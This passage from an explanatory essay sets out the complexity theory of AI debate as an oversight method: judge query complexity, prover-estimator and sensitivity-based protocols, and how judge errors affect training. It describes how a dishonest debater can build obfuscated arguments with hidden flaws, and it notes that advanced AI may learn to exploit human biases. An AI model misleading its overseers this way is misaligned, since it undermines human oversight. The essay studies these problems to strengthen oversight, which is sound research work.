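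All of this assumes optimal play. One reader objected that no machine we can build plays optimally, since it would have to solve problems outside P efficiently. The arguments for the safety of these proposals therefore don't cover the models developers would train. For debate, the objection assumes that P ≠ PSPACE, but for the proposals that reach EXP it needs no unproved assumption.

Another reader replied that trained models will fall short of the optimum, but that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful. People reasonably put more trust in a learning algorithm if they can prove that it would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. The same reader accepted that real models need guarantees that hold away from the optimum, and doubted that P describes human abilities well. A person can solve a 3-SAT problem with ten conditions even though 3-SAT is NP-complete,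 but can't multiply a trillion numbers even though multiplication is in P. Hubinger described his proofs as something like analogies for how powerful each proposal is in theory.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Debate needs two AI systems, but the theorem IP = PSPACE shows that one is enough to convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, if the judge can ask random questions. The proof turns the problem into a formula in which 0 stands for false and 1 for true, then has the judge evaluate the formula at other numbers, such as 5. This works only if every step of the problem has a formula. Suppose one step asks Maria whether she would mind an email going to a customer (0) or a journalist (1). She can answer for both, but 5 doesn't correspond to any recipient, so she can't provide the value the judge needs.

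Researchers therefore treat human judgment as an oracle and look for theorems that hold whatever the oracle answers. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the PSPACE result for debate is such a theorem, because the judge only has to answer real questions.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) were concerned that debate requires two AI systems of equal ability, one of them truthful. In *How to Avoid Debate*, they asked whether a single system could be enough in some cases. Earlier work had shown that a single system can't be enough for every task. For example, suppose a contract of 10,000 clauses is acceptable only if every clause is. One bad clause changes the verdict, so the judge has to check them all.

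If the verdict would change only when at least 1% of the clauses are bad, the judge can check a random sample. By the 3/p rule, if that many are bad, checking 300 clauses gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. The AI system has to commit to all its answers first, so that it can't change them after learning which ones the judge will check. In general, if the conclusion survives errors in a fraction ε of the judgments, on the order of 1/ε checks are enough. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give a method that needs only one query if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. That may suit a database, because there is a standard way to extend a table of data to such a polynomial, but it would again require Maria to have a view about recipient number 5.

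### How much the judge has to read

Polynomial time can still be far more than any person has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, therefore count how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read, which they call debate query complexity. Their main tool is also called cross-examination, but it involves no copies of the debaters. It applies to any task that a circuit of s gates can perform, where each gate combines two bits into one:

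1. Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0, and writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can name that one instead.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes three more.
4. If Bob has found an error, he wins. Otherwise Alice does.

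If every gate were right, the final output would be right too, so when the claim is false, Bob can always find a wrong gate. For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge has to read 23 bits. Alice and Bob only have to run the circuit, so they don't need unlimited computing power.

The judge has to read more when the disputed step is a human judgment, since comparing even two short answers means reading thousands of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions affect the total.

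Their main theorem is that the judge can decide a problem by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input, exactly when the problem is in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and a hint of polynomial length. The hint can depend only on the input's length. It doesn't have to be computable, so the class includes some undecidable problems. One example is the problem of deciding, given an input of n ones, whether program number n ever finishes, since a one-bit hint can give the answer for each n.

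The proof that O(log n) bits are enough applies cross-examination to the judge's own work. In a debate about a PSPACE problem, the judge's final check takes polynomial time, so a polynomial-size circuit can do it. Alice writes out that computation too, and Bob points to an error in it. Conversely, a judge who reads a·log₂ n bits can see at most nᵃ different sequences of answers, so the hint can supply a polynomial-length table of what the judge would do after each one.

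For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' lower bound is that the judge must read around 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of the input. They write that around 20 is enough however complex the problem is, but their upper bound depends on how much work the judge's check would have taken. If the check needs a circuit of n³ gates for an input of n bits, the upper bound is 63 bits, which is still very little.

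### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

For hard problems in PSPACE, both debaters would need enormous computing power. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people, who lack that power, debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

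Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it has factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying the false one each time would amount to factoring the number. A debater who guesses would need about 1,000 correct guesses in a row.

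Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, since factoring is well known to be hard. The arguments about physics were more troubling because they looked like honest ones. To build such a misleading argument, the dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true, argues that it supports the wrong answer, and repeats this many times. Some of the sub-claims will be false, and together they can support almost anything. An honest argument may also consist of dozens of steps that all have to be right, so the judge can't reject every argument that depends on many steps.

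They concluded that with debaters limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. Most of the apparent gain from debate then disappears. The judge can still trust an argument if it is short enough to check in full, or if overturning it would take many errors.

### Making the argument robust

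In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim whose probability he has got wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and nobody can tell which, so Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1 and her reward is small. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 0.01.

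Bob can defeat any false argument in this way, on average over the questions, with computing power not too far above Alice's. But he can also defeat some true ones. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only small changes in the probability of the conclusion. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error. The number of sub-claims per step, q, also has to be small, because Bob's computation grows like 2^(3q). With 99 sub-claims, it would be multiplied by about 10⁸⁹.

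*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that avoids this growth. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or fail to support the claim. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so in that case he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a paper she is wrong about. The debate then continues about that paper.

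If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single failure would overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in 50. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, so he doesn't have to look for the failure.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight, so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the example, the sum is smallest when each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or roughly 4. If Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to these weights, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever Alice's conclusion is false.

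Suppose each paper's soundness depends in turn on 99 further sub-claims, and so on for five levels. Each debate has at least a 1/4⁵ chance, or about one in 1,000, of tracing a false claim down to a false statement that the judge can check. Catching Alice therefore takes at most about 1,000 debates on average, and about 3,000 are enough for a 95% chance. Checking everything would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion.

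This saving disappears if every sub-claim has to be true, because ρ then equals the number of sub-claims. Examples include the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors and a long mathematical proof in which every step matters. In such cases, an honest Alice may have to find a different argument or lose.

Li and colleagues' protocol guarantees that honesty is the best strategy on every question, while the earlier protocol guarantees this only on average. They also prove a matching lower bound. If human judgment is an oracle and the statements at the bottom of the argument are all different, any protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ judgments, where d is the number of levels. For ρ = 4 and d = 5, being right 95% of the time takes at least about 920 judgments. This total includes both Bob's and the judge's questions to the oracle. If Bob can predict human judgments well, he can do most of the searching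 himself and show the judge a single false statement. Li and colleagues conclude that a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works internally to do fundamentally better.

### When the judge is wrong

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), formal analyses of debate treat human judgments "as defining what is correct". Even rare random errors in those judgments can hide a rare event that the protocol is looking for. With five levels and ρ = 4, a dishonest Alice might lose only one debate in 1,000. If the judge gets 1% of the final statements wrong, an honest Alice loses 1% of her debates and a dishonest one loses about 1.1%, a difference that is hard to detect. Asking three people and taking the majority reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03% if their errors are independent.

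Wrong verdicts also interfere with training, because debaters learn from verdicts what the judge will accept. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how many wrong answers debaters give while they learn. Suppose the best learner makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is right. Lechner and colleagues prove that for some problems, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to kd. A learner that is shown answers instead of verdicts, with k of the answers wrong, makes about k + √(kd) + d mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 mistakes with debate and about 140 without it. Debaters do worse because they never see the right answer, only whether one argument convinced the judge. In another example, debaters who oppose each other can get half of all questions wrong however long they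 train, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

Asking more people doesn't remove errors they share. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) identifies such errors as a weakness of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's biases. The institute's plan for showing that a system trained by debate is safe, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and excludes questions that involve value judgments.

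For values, the difficulty remains even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the town council uses a debate to decide whether to publish the residents' letters with their names. Alice and Bob might narrow the dispute from hundreds of letters to whether openness matters more than one writer's privacy. Maria would answer no as judge, and Jonas would answer yes. Either answer is correct under the theorems, which define correctness by what the judge says. Debate greatly reduces the number of judgments the council needs, but neither debater can win by showing that the judge has the wrong values.
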